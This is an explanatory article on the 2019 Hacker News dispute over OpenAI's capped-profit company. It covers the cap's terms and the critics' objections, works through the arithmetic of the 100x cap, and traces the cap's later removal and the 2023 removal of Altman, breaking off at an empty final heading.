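# The Hacker News dispute over OpenAI's capped-profit company, March 2019

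## What OpenAI announced on 11 March 2019

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory that had run as a nonprofit since 2015, announced that most of its staff now worked for a new company, OpenAI LP. Outsiders could invest in the company and profit up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. Many readers of Hacker News, a forum for programmers and start-up founders, objected. Sam Altman, the new company's chief executive, and other OpenAI staff answered them in the comments.

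They disagreed mainly over whether a cap that high would ever limit returns, and whether the nonprofit could keep its mission and its control once the company had taken investors' money. Both questions depend on the exact terms, and the anger is hard to understand without knowing what OpenAI had promised earlier.

### OpenAI before the announcement

The founders introduced the laboratory in December 2015 with a short post, *Introducing OpenAI*. OpenAI (2015) wrote that its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs. They and other donors, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor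 Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

The post was slightly more guarded in 2015 than it is now. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI as wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the online version now reads only "as possible".

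In private, the founders had been less settled about money and openness than the post suggested. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails in order, many of them made public years later through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. In the first, from May 2015, Altman proposed that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit while the people building it got "startup-like compensation if it works". That November, Musk thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity. Musk also pressed for the $1 billion figure, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that it would make sense to be less open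 as the laboratory got closer to building AI. Combining a charity with a company was therefore an old idea inside OpenAI, but readers in March 2019 could not see these emails and judged the new company against the public pledges.

OpenAI restated its principles in its Charter in April 2018. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI that month, described the Charter as governing how the organisation approached its mission. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, was to humanity. It also promised that if another project that shared its values and concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop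 competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources" and expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Fortune (2019) reported that Musk, until then the biggest donor, also reduced his commitment, and that OpenAI attributed his departure to a conflict of interest with Tesla, whose commercial interest in AI was growing.

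GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It was a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), according to OpenAI's 2020 tax return as reproduced by Siviq. OpenAI published its results and a smaller version but held the full model back, citing the risk of misuse. Some people who worried about AI approved of this restraint. *Is OpenAI increasing the existential risks related to AI?*, a later discussion on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists the decision among the points in OpenAI's favour. Other people thought the decision was a publicity stunt.

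Critics had been attacking OpenAI over GPT-2 for a month when OpenAI LP appeared. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written on 12 March 2019 and published the following year, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2020) said the attacks on the new company felt like an extension of the earlier ones. They seemed to come from people who already thought OpenAI hyped its work and who now saw it trading researchers' goodwill for money to buy computer chips. This is one observer's impression, but it would help explain why people put so little trust in OpenAI's assurances about the new structure.

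### How OpenAI LP worked

The "LP" stands for limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners hold a financial stake but do not manage it. According to OpenAI's announcement (2019), the general partner was the original charity, OpenAI, Inc., which the post calls OpenAI Nonprofit. The limited partners were the investors and employees. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company, and holding a stake gave investors and employees no say in running it.

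Investors and employees signed paperwork that opened with large purple boxes of warning text. They agreed that OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter always came before their returns, even if they lost part or all of their stake. For example, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a race that would displace safety work, even if investors then got little or nothing.

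OpenAI later described much the same arrangement to the US tax authority in its return for 2021. It reported that the partnership agreement had to put the nonprofit's charitable purposes ahead of maximising profits for the other participants. It also added that it controlled the partnership "through control of its general partner". According to this account, which is still OpenAI's own, the mission's priority was part of the partnership's legal terms as well as a statement in a blog post.

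OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each limited partner in advance, set as a multiple of the sum invested. The partner receives whatever the stake earns over its lifetime, up to the cap, and OpenAI Nonprofit receives anything above it.

For the first round of investors, m was 100. TechCrunch gave the example that day of someone who invested $10 million, for whom the cap would apply only after the stake had earned $1 billion. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI called 100 times "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress and the risk fell. It also capped employees' returns but gave no figure for them.

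An OpenAI speaker in STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a Stanford talk, compared a capped-profit stake to a bond. A bond ends once the borrower has paid it off, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company have a claim on its profits for as long as it exists. The comparison fits only the upper limit on returns, because a bondholder is normally promised a fixed sum and OpenAI LP did not promise its investors any return.

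OpenAI defended the high cap by arguing that success would make it look small. If the company built AGI, OpenAI expected it to generate "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff, and all of that surplus would belong to the nonprofit. This argument depends on success on that scale, because if OpenAI became merely a very profitable company, investors might never reach their cap, and the nonprofit would then receive no surplus.

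Two rules were meant to keep the board honest:

- Only a minority of its members could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time.
- Only members without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the nonprofit's mission might conflict. OpenAI counted any decision about payouts to investors and employees among these.

The board had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Three members worked for OpenAI LP: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was the board's chairman and the company's chief technology officer. OpenAI now lists the other five members on 11 March as Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis. TechCrunch's list, published that day, has Sue Yoon instead of Zilis.

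Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, along with the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, but OpenAI did not explain whether the rules treated a foundation's stake as its founder's. It also did not explain who would decide whether a question involved a conflict. OpenAI hoped the structure would last until the mission was complete, but said it "may update our implementation as the world changes". It changed the structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

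Day-to-day work was supposed to stay the same. OpenAI LP had around 100 people, divided between capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy. The nonprofit governed the company and kept its own educational programmes and some policy initiatives. The nonprofit's tax return for 2020 lists 11 employees and records that it had contributed assets to the partnership.

### Why OpenAI wanted investors

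The main reason OpenAI gave was cost. It wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than its founders had planned. It would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, in hiring and keeping talented people, and in building AI supercomputers. Sutskever wrote on Reddit the same day, in a comment that TechCrunch quoted, that without a massive increase in spending on computing there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge of AI research". If OpenAI's estimate was right, even the full $1 billion that donors had committed in 2015 would not have been enough.

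The emails give some idea of how quickly the scale had changed. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk the terms of a proposed deal in which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Salaries were a problem even earlier. In February 2016 OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 a year each, plus a small amount of Y Combinator stock, while one founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares of its own to offer, but OpenAI LP could give its staff something close to start-up equity. Fortune noted that OpenAI was also at a disadvantage because many of its corporate rivals belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and so did not have to pay market rates for computing.

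OpenAI did need the money, though none of this shows that 100 times their investment was the right limit on investors' returns. Jack Clark, its policy director, told TechCrunch that OpenAI had been discussing the change with everyone involved for more than a year. In October 2019, after Microsoft had invested $1 billion, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*).

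OpenAI did not offer a business plan in March. It was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. The first investors were therefore buying a share of income that had no source yet, and the company had told them in writing that their returns came second.

### Hacker News and Y Combinator

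Anyone with a Hacker News account can post links and comment on them. Other users vote for the links they like, and each vote adds a point. The site ranks links by points and age, so a popular one spends some hours on the front page and then moves down the rankings. Comments appear beneath the link, with replies nested under them, and votes also affect their order. A copy of a later thread about the company, jspann's *OpenAI to become for-profit company*, shows 1,346 points and 225 comments. Such numbers reflect what participating users thought worth reading. They don't measure opinion among programmers in general, and users may vote for a link without agreeing with it.

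Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests small sums in startups and trains their founders. Altman had been its president for five years. On Friday 8 March 2019, three days before the OpenAI announcement, Y Combinator said that he was giving up that post to spend more time on AI while remaining as chairman (Somerville, 2019, *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*). TechCrunch mistakenly reported that he had left the chairmanship. *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down* (Modgil) quotes Y Combinator as saying that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman" and had already passed the operational work to other partners.

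When Altman replied to critics on Hacker News, the forum belonged to Y Combinator, which he had just stopped running but where he still had a senior role. Y Combinator's research arm, YC Research, was one of OpenAI's 2015 donors, and Altman later listed OpenAI in *YC Changes* as one of four groups that YC Research was supporting. YC Research had also issued the offer letters to OpenAI's first researchers, which included a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups as part of their pay. These ties are not evidence that anyone steered the discussion.

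Altman's chairmanship seems not to have lasted long. On 20 May 2019, Altman (2019) announced on Y Combinator's blog that Geoff Ralston was taking over as president. Altman wrote that he would stay on as "an advisor" and did not mention being chairman.

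## What the critics said and how OpenAI staff answered

A link to OpenAI's announcement appeared on Hacker News the same day. It received 269 points, the fifth-highest score for an OpenAI link in 2019, according to Plushcap's list *OpenAI on HN*. A post about GPT-2 had received 426 points a month earlier, and one about Microsoft's investment received 1,119 that July.

No full copy of the thread was available, and the only comment quoted here is one by Greg Brockman. The objections below come mainly from TechCrunch's report that day and Irpan's essay the next day, neither of which quotes Hacker News. Both are good evidence of what people disliked about OpenAI LP that week, but they don't show which objections readers put to Altman or what he answered.

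### Why OpenAI did not become a public benefit corporation

OpenAI had defended its design by writing, in a passage TechCrunch quoted, that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance" between raising money and serving the mission. Someone asked why it had not used the public benefit corporation, an obvious candidate. Brockman replied on Hacker News on 11 March that "we needed to custom-write rules" and gave as examples a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns, and full control for the nonprofit.

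Brockman's reply is on record because *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) cites it in a note. In this open letter, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a later restructuring. The letter uses the reply to support its argument that OpenAI had chosen its checks on profit deliberately.

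Their letter also helps explain what Brockman meant. The public can't sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's stated purpose, but shareholders can sue if the directors neglect profit. OpenAI LP's investors, by contrast, had agreed that the Charter came first.

That is a good reason to write special rules but a weaker one for rejecting the public benefit corporation altogether, because Brockman does not explain in the quoted passage why OpenAI could not have added the same rules to one.

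### The size of the cap

TechCrunch reported concern that the structure was "limited" in name only. It suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals while still allowing investors huge returns. It had no evidence, though, that investors would have accepted those terms. Irpan likened a return of 100 times to what an early investor in a really good start-up might make, though he said an early investor in one of the very best would get more. If that is right, OpenAI would have had to do extraordinarily well before the cap reduced its first investors' returns.

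Other critics called the limit a ploy to promote exaggerated expectations of returns, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, an article summarising a later MIT Technology Review profile of the company. OpenAI had no products but had just invited investors to think about making 100 times their money. TechCrunch was also suspicious. It compared the offer to selling real estate on Mars and left readers to decide whether OpenAI's staff were "confidence workers, or merely confident ones".

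The complaint that returns of 100 times were a fantasy doesn't fit very well with the complaint that the cap was unfairly generous. If such returns were a fantasy, the cap was irrelevant, and nobody was going to get rich at the public's expense.

OpenAI answered that success would be far larger than the critics imagined. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes Brockman as saying that a successful OpenAI would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", and that "all but a fraction" would return to the world. Zvi gives no date or source for these words, so it is unclear whether they come from the thread. *Not for Private Gain* attributes the first phrase to a podcast that Brockman recorded in April 2019.

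Altman made the same case more dramatically in an interview that the letter's notes date to May 2019. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". (A light cone is roughly everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach.) He thought it was "for sure not okay" for one group of investors to own that. In 2021 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI had been very nervous about the incentive created by unlimited profit, "where more is always better".

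Even 100 times the early investments would be small compared with wealth on that scale. But this doesn't explain why investors needed 100 times rather than 20, which was TechCrunch's point. OpenAI's only answer to that was its general statement about risk.

### The nonprofit promise

Irpan found that the angriest reactions were about betrayal. The critics had valued nonprofit AI laboratories, and now there was one fewer. They had expected OpenAI to be free of the incentives that drive ordinary companies. If nonprofit status was central to OpenAI's identity, the change looked disingenuous, and it was hard to say what still distinguished OpenAI from any other AI start-up trying to make money quickly.

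TechCrunch compared the new company with OpenAI's 2015 pledge to work without needing a financial return. It said the pledge left little room for interpretation, and that OpenAI would now make decisions "very much informed by that need". TechCrunch still expected important research from the company, but thought readers would be more justified in seeing a profit motive behind that research.

The critics could have made this case even stronger, because OpenAI's leaders had repeated the promise several times since 2015. The letter *Not for Private Gain* collects some examples. In March 2017 Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In 2018 Brockman told a congressional hearing that the question of who owned the technology was core to the organisation, and said, "We think it belongs to everyone." The nonprofit raised $130.5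 million from donors who, according to the letter, believed in its mission.

OpenAI's staff replied that they had no realistic alternative. Sutskever put this most plainly in a Reddit comment that day about the cost of computing. Altman explained it more fully in 2023, in remarks also quoted in the letter. He said OpenAI had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit" and needed some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too many. He remembered someone saying at the time that "not enough will happen" at a nonprofit and "too much will happen" at a for-profit company.

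Jack Clark, the policy director, played down the change in an email to TechCrunch. Clark wrote that Sutskever and Brockman led the research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management", and that the arrangement "isn't much of a shift internally". That may well have been true of daily work, but the critics' objections were about what OpenAI owed to people outside it.

OpenAI's need for money reasonably explains why it changed its mind. TechCrunch accepted much of this explanation, observing that it is hard to outspend giant companies in a field where success depends partly on budgets. But OpenAI knew in 2015 that it would be competing with those companies, and it made its promise anyway. Someone could therefore agree that OpenAI needed investors and still think it had broken that promise.

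### Fears of further changes

Having watched OpenAI change its structure once, critics wanted to know what would prevent it from doing so again. Irpan listed several versions of this worry:

- OpenAI might later raise the limit from 100 times to 1,000 times.
- Board members with stakes in the company, though a minority, might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions.
- The culture might change slowly. Irpan wrote that culture "grows organically and bleeds organically", so the new company could be a first step towards something worse without anyone having planned it.

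The limits on which board members could vote addressed part of this concern. But they couldn't preserve OpenAI's culture, and OpenAI had reserved the right to update the structure, so its assurance about the future depended largely on the board that had just approved the change. Critics who no longer trusted that board had little reason to be reassured.

### Whether OpenAI believed its own argument

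OpenAI assumed in much of its defence that AGI was a serious possibility. TechCrunch disputed this, calling AGI a poorly defined concept that was "nowhere near being achieved", but agreed that a laboratory with a large budget and enormous computing resources was more likely to develop it.

Irpan thought this disagreement explained why the argument was so bad-tempered. Supporters of OpenAI LP generally gave AGI at least about a 5% chance of arriving in the near term. If you accept that estimate, OpenAI's case for taking investors' money and capping their returns follows fairly easily.

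Supporters tended to assume the critics had not understood the argument, and wrote blog posts explaining it again. Irpan thought this was a mistake, because the critics did understand the argument but "they don't think OpenAI believes their own argument". They saw talk of AGI as a front for an organisation that wanted to stay solvent.

Irpan guessed that people who had worked in machine learning for a long time had seen plenty of companies mislead investors about their abilities, and said that OpenAI's behaviour was "not too different" from the outside. Irpan also thought both sides were committing the typical mind fallacy, which is assuming that other people think as you do. Some people couldn't imagine that anyone sincerely expected AGI soon, while others couldn't imagine that anyone sincerely ruled it out for the next 50 years.

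Irpan thought OpenAI was sincere. He reasoned that an organisation whose founding statement is about AGI will attract people who take AGI seriously, and that they will make it behave accordingly, which will attract more of them. Current and former employees were tweeting cautious support after what seemed to have been a lot of internal discussion, although Irpan pointed out that unhappy staff might have been keeping quiet.

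Irpan was not an obvious partisan, having put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10% when writing the essay, though by the time it came out in 2020 the estimate was 10% by 2035. The diagnosis is still one person's impression of an online argument. It explains why telling critics how much AGI would be worth was unlikely to win them over to a cap of 100 times. But it doesn't answer the complaint about the nonprofit promise or the fear of further changes, because people could believe that everyone at OpenAI was sincere and still worry about how investors' money would affect the organisation.

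### The case for the change

According to Irpan, supporters called the for-profit company a necessary evil. They argued that without the money, OpenAI would have no credible chance of building AGI and would lose its say in government policy on AGI.

Irpan's own verdict was "yeah okay, let's see where this goes". Irpan reasoned that if AGI came soon, OpenAI would have needed the money, and it already had a safety team. If it didn't, some investors would lose money on the kind of risky bet venture capitalists knowingly make, and the world would get some interesting research. Irpan didn't consider the possibility that OpenAI might make a lot of money well before it built AGI. In that case investors would have a lot to gain from weakening the cap, and the critics' fears would matter much more.

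Irpan also doubted that a company had to be a nonprofit to care about catastrophic risks, since "you can't make money if you're dead". In a note added in 2020, Irpan conceded that organisations find it much harder to coordinate once profits are involved.

On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of advanced AI, a link post titled *[Link] OpenAI LP* drew no comments. People who worried about those dangers discussed the company elsewhere and disagreed about it. Some thought OpenAI's real aim was now to make money from its recent advances. Others found the change moderately encouraging. They expected AGI to come from a coalition with massive resources rather than from a flash of insight in a basement, so they valued a laboratory's ability to raise money without giving up much safety. One person also suggested that pressure for short-term profit could make OpenAI safer by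 pushing it towards AI systems built for specific tasks and away from AGI, but considered this a weak argument.

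## Whether a cap of 100 times limited anything

In *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of a Chicago Booth economics podcast, co-host Luigi Zingales hears that a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. He reacts much as the critics did in 2019, saying, "It's almost infinite return." Whether the cap was effectively that high depends on what OpenAI was worth when the investor bought in and how much it grew afterwards.

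### How large OpenAI had to become

The best clue to the starting value comes from Vinod Khosla, whose firm, Khosla Ventures, invested in the first round. According to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026), Khosla put in $50 million for 5% of the company at a $1 billion valuation. A cap of 100 times would have limited the firm's return to $5 billion.

Suppose first that Khosla Ventures kept its full 5% and that every stake had an equal claim on the company's value. Its stake would be worth $5 billion once OpenAI was worth $100 billion, so the company would have to grow 100 times for the investment to do the same. If OpenAI was actually worth $2 billion at the start, it would have to reach $200 billion.

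But start-ups keep issuing new stakes to raise money and pay staff, and each issue shrinks everyone else's share. This is called dilution, and it raises the target:

*valuation needed = 100 × starting valuation ÷ fraction of the original share that the investor still holds*

For example, suppose OpenAI held five more funding rounds and gave new investors 20% of the company each time. Khosla Ventures' stake would shrink from 5% to about 1.6% (5% × 0.8⁵), and OpenAI would have to be worth about $305 billion for that stake to be worth $5 billion.

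Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in April 2025, so it had easily passed the first target and almost reached the second. It has grown a lot since:

| Date | Valuation | Value of an undiluted 5% | Share the investor could lose to dilution and still have $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $300 billion | $15 billion | 67% |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $25 billion | 80% |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | 88% |
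| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | 92% |

The October figure is calculated from the nonprofit's new stake, 26% worth about $130 billion according to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the restructuring. The latest figure comes from Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). A few days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report that put the amount raised at $15 billion. OpenAI had abolished the cap by the end of October 2025, so the last two rows only show what the cap might have meant if it had remained.

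The last column is the most useful because Khosla Ventures' actual dilution isn't public. By October 2025, the firm could have lost four fifths of its original share to dilution and still held a stake worth 100 times its investment. Critics who thought OpenAI would never grow large enough for the cap to matter were wrong.

The critics had a better case that the cap was too high. TechCrunch had suggested a cap of 10 or 20 times. Without dilution, a cap of 20 times would have taken effect once OpenAI was worth $20 billion, and it would have limited Khosla Ventures to $1 billion. The cap of 100 times allowed the firm up to $4 billion more, which would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit.

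Some evidence suggests that Khosla's investment looked very risky at the time. He told Lazarus that it was the largest first cheque he had written in 40 years, by a factor of two, and that he sent his own investors a letter apologising for how "foolhardy" it looked. This fits OpenAI's argument that the cap had to match the risk. But it is a successful investor's recollection seven years later, and it doesn't show whether he would have accepted a lower cap, such as 20 times.

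### Why a high valuation does not trigger the cap

A valuation is an estimate based on what the newest investors paid. If someone pays $10 billion for 1% of a company, people say the company is worth $1 trillion, but the earlier investors receive none of that money. OpenAI's cap limited payouts, so Khosla Ventures could have held a stake worth $5 billion on paper for years without receiving anything, and the nonprofit would have received none of the returns above the cap either.

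To reach the cap, OpenAI would have had to make profits and distribute them instead of spending them on computing. It was reportedly still spending far more than it earned, so payouts on that scale were a long way off.

The order of payment mattered too. *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, describes a "staged profit waterfall", in which groups are paid in turn as profits arrive. According to the profile, the earliest investors and employees came first, and Microsoft was to get most of its near-term return from a share of profits. The nonprofit was to get the surplus once the caps were reached. If this is right, multiplying Khosla's percentage by OpenAI's valuation gives only a rough idea of what the stake was worth.

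A cap can still affect investors before any payout. If Khosla Ventures had wanted to sell its stake, and the cap passed to the buyer, no sensible buyer would have paid more than $5 billion, because the stake could never pay out more than that, however much OpenAI was worth. The closer OpenAI came to its investors' limits, the less they stood to gain from further growth. This gave them a reason to want the cap removed long before OpenAI had any profits to share.

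### How the cap changed after 2019

OpenAI planned to lower the cap for later investors, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 was the first big test of that plan. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. The cap of 100 times therefore does not apply to all of OpenAI's investors.

In an interview with Ezra Klein published in June 2021 as *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, Altman said that the cap had "come down every time we've raised more money" and was in "single digits now". He was presumably talking about the terms for new investors, since first-round investors already had their agreements.

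This tightened the cap, but a lower multiple on a larger investment can still allow a larger payout. Khosla's $50 million at 100 times allowed $5 billion, while $1 billion at nine times would allow $9 billion. Later investors also bought in at higher prices, so the company might have to become much more valuable before they reached even a single-digit cap. Someone who invested at a valuation of $100 billion with a cap of eight times would reach the cap at a valuation of $800 billion, assuming no dilution.

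Altman sounded very confident in the arrangement. He told Klein that with a powerful AI the cap would be "somewhat trivial to hit". He also said OpenAI had already worked out how public ownership would follow once investors had received their agreed returns, and that "the ink is dry on that".

*Non-profit motives*, a 2023 article in The Economist, reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap of 100 times would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, Khosla Ventures' limit would go from $5 billion to $6 billion after the first increase, about $12 billion after the fifth and $31 billion after the tenth. In 2019, Irpan had listed a rise from 100 to 1,000 times among the critics' fears. On this schedule, the cap would have passed 1,000 times with the thirteenth increase, in 2037.

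The change also meant that an investor's gains might never reach the cap. A fixed cap eventually stops gains, however slowly they come, but a stake below a cap that rises 20% a year never reaches it if the stake grows by less than 20% a year. OpenAI could also have raised its investors' maximum payout by delaying distributions. The nonprofit would then have received a surplus only if OpenAI grew very fast for a long time.

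### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

OpenAI first proposed ordinary shares in December 2024, arguing in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that they would let it raise money "with conventional terms like others in this space". Investors in an earlier funding round, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion, had reportedly made their money conditional on a restructuring that would remove the cap.

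On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace the capped-profit structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but didn't in "a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that serving everyone who wanted to use OpenAI's AI required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes would remove the cap, and that Altman expected better access to capital to help OpenAI buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do".

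The argument about competition is roughly that OpenAI designed the cap for a future in which one company built AGI and captured a huge part of the world's wealth. If several companies built it, they would compete on price and none would earn that much. The nonprofit's claim on the surplus would then be worth less, and the cap would do less good.

If OpenAI was unlikely to make enough money to reach the cap, investors had little reason to object to it. Their wish to remove it suggests that at least some of them thought very large profits were still possible.

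In *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), the Hacker News thread about the letter, one user took the same passage to imply that OpenAI's leaders no longer expected a single winner. Another replied that OpenAI would say this "regardless of what they truly believe", because it justified removing the cap and so made fundraising easier.

Altman's point about complexity is stronger. Stakes with different caps are hard to value or to use to pay for an acquisition. Ordinary stock solves this even if nobody expects to reach a cap. That is a reason to simplify the investors' claims, but it doesn't settle how much OpenAI should pay the nonprofit for giving up its own.

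Neither reason deals with Altman's warning to Klein that very powerful AI systems should not come with "an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". Competition doesn't remove that incentive and may well strengthen it.

### What the nonprofit gave up

When news of OpenAI's restructuring plans broke in September 2024, Jacob Hilton, a former employee who joined before it became a capped-profit company, said that if OpenAI removed the caps from investments it had already accepted, the nonprofit would effectively be giving billions of dollars to the investors.

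This is correct even if there are no profits yet, because a right to future profits is worth something today. But how much the nonprofit lost overall depends on what it got in return.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced for OpenAI's board that the nonprofit now held equity worth about $130 billion and would get more if the company reached a valuation milestone. Not For Private Gain's *November update* compares the old and new terms and confirms that the nonprofit no longer has any right to profits above a cap.

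A simplified calculation shows when this exchange favours the nonprofit. Let *C* be the most that all investors and employees together could have received under their caps, and *P* the total profit that OpenAI ever distributes. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would get nothing until *P* exceeded *C*, after which its total would be *P* − *C*. With a 26% stake, it gets 0.26*P* from the beginning. The exchange therefore favours the nonprofit if *P* is less than about 1.35 times *C*.

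Suppose the caps added up to $200 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Total profit distributed | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $0 | $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |

This ignores later dilution of the nonprofit's stake, which would make the new deal worse for the nonprofit, and the extra shares it might receive, which would make the deal better. The reported 20% annual rises would have increased *C* and made the old deal worse.

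So the nonprofit does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is enormously successful. The cap was meant for enormous success, the same possibility OpenAI had relied on to defend a limit as high as 100 times.

Zvi, who calls the change a theft, estimates that it transferred hundreds of billions of dollars to investors. For the nonprofit to have lost even $200 billion at the October 2025 valuation, its old rights must have been worth at least $330 billion, or about two thirds of the company. That is possible if the caps were low and OpenAI's future profits are very large. But outsiders would need every investor's terms to check the estimate, and OpenAI had announced a cap only for the first round. A loss of that size also would not by itself prove theft, since the nonprofit's board agreed to the exchange and the nonprofit received a large stake.

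OpenAI's growth since 2019 supports its claim that a cap of 100 times could limit investors' returns. But OpenAI removed the cap when the company's valuation had made it important, and before any known payout had reached it. There is no public sign that the nonprofit ever received any profit from above the cap.

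## Whether the nonprofit kept its mission and control

Abolishing the cap ended the nonprofit's claim on surplus profits but left its authority over the company in place. Critics had doubted in 2019 that this authority would survive once investors and staff stood to make a lot of money. It has survived legally, because the OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's directors. But the nonprofit's board used it to remove Altman in 2023 and had to agree within five days to reinstate him. A year later OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control.

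### From research to products

In March 2019 OpenAI said it was working only on new technology. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing it to market. OpenAI explained that building a product, the obvious way to cover its costs, would mean changing its focus.

OpenAI announced its first commercial product in June 2020, a service that let other companies send text to its language models and receive text in reply. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and a $20-a-month subscription in February 2023. By then Microsoft had invested another $2 billion and had just agreed to invest $10 billion more.

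None of this broke the 2019 terms, which let the company earn money as long as the mission came first. OpenAI also had a reasonable argument that sales would pay for research. But TechCrunch had predicted that the need for a return would influence OpenAI's decisions, and within four years OpenAI was running a large consumer business.

The nonprofit kept one important power over its biggest investor. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. In principle, the board could have denied Microsoft access to the company's most valuable technology.

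### The removal of Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it and that it had lost confidence in him. The board had six members. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, made the decision without Altman and Brockman.

OpenAI's directors did not need anyone's permission to remove Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for a new board concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

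The directors had much less power over what happened next. Brockman resigned. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board stepped down. The board still controlled the company but risked losing nearly all its staff. Altman returned within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a seat.

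Money probably influenced the outcome, though it is hard to know how much. Employees held stakes in the company and expected to sell some of them at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. But the board also explained its decision badly, and many employees seem to have trusted Altman.

The staff of an ordinary charity could also have threatened to quit, but a rich investor would have been much less likely to offer to hire them all and provide the computers and licences they needed to continue their work. OpenAI's investors and employees got their way even though the 2019 paperwork gave them no vote.

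Irpan had cited OpenAI's safety team as one reason to give the new company a chance. In 2024 roughly half of OpenAI's safety researchers left, and many of them said the company was giving safety a lower priority.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

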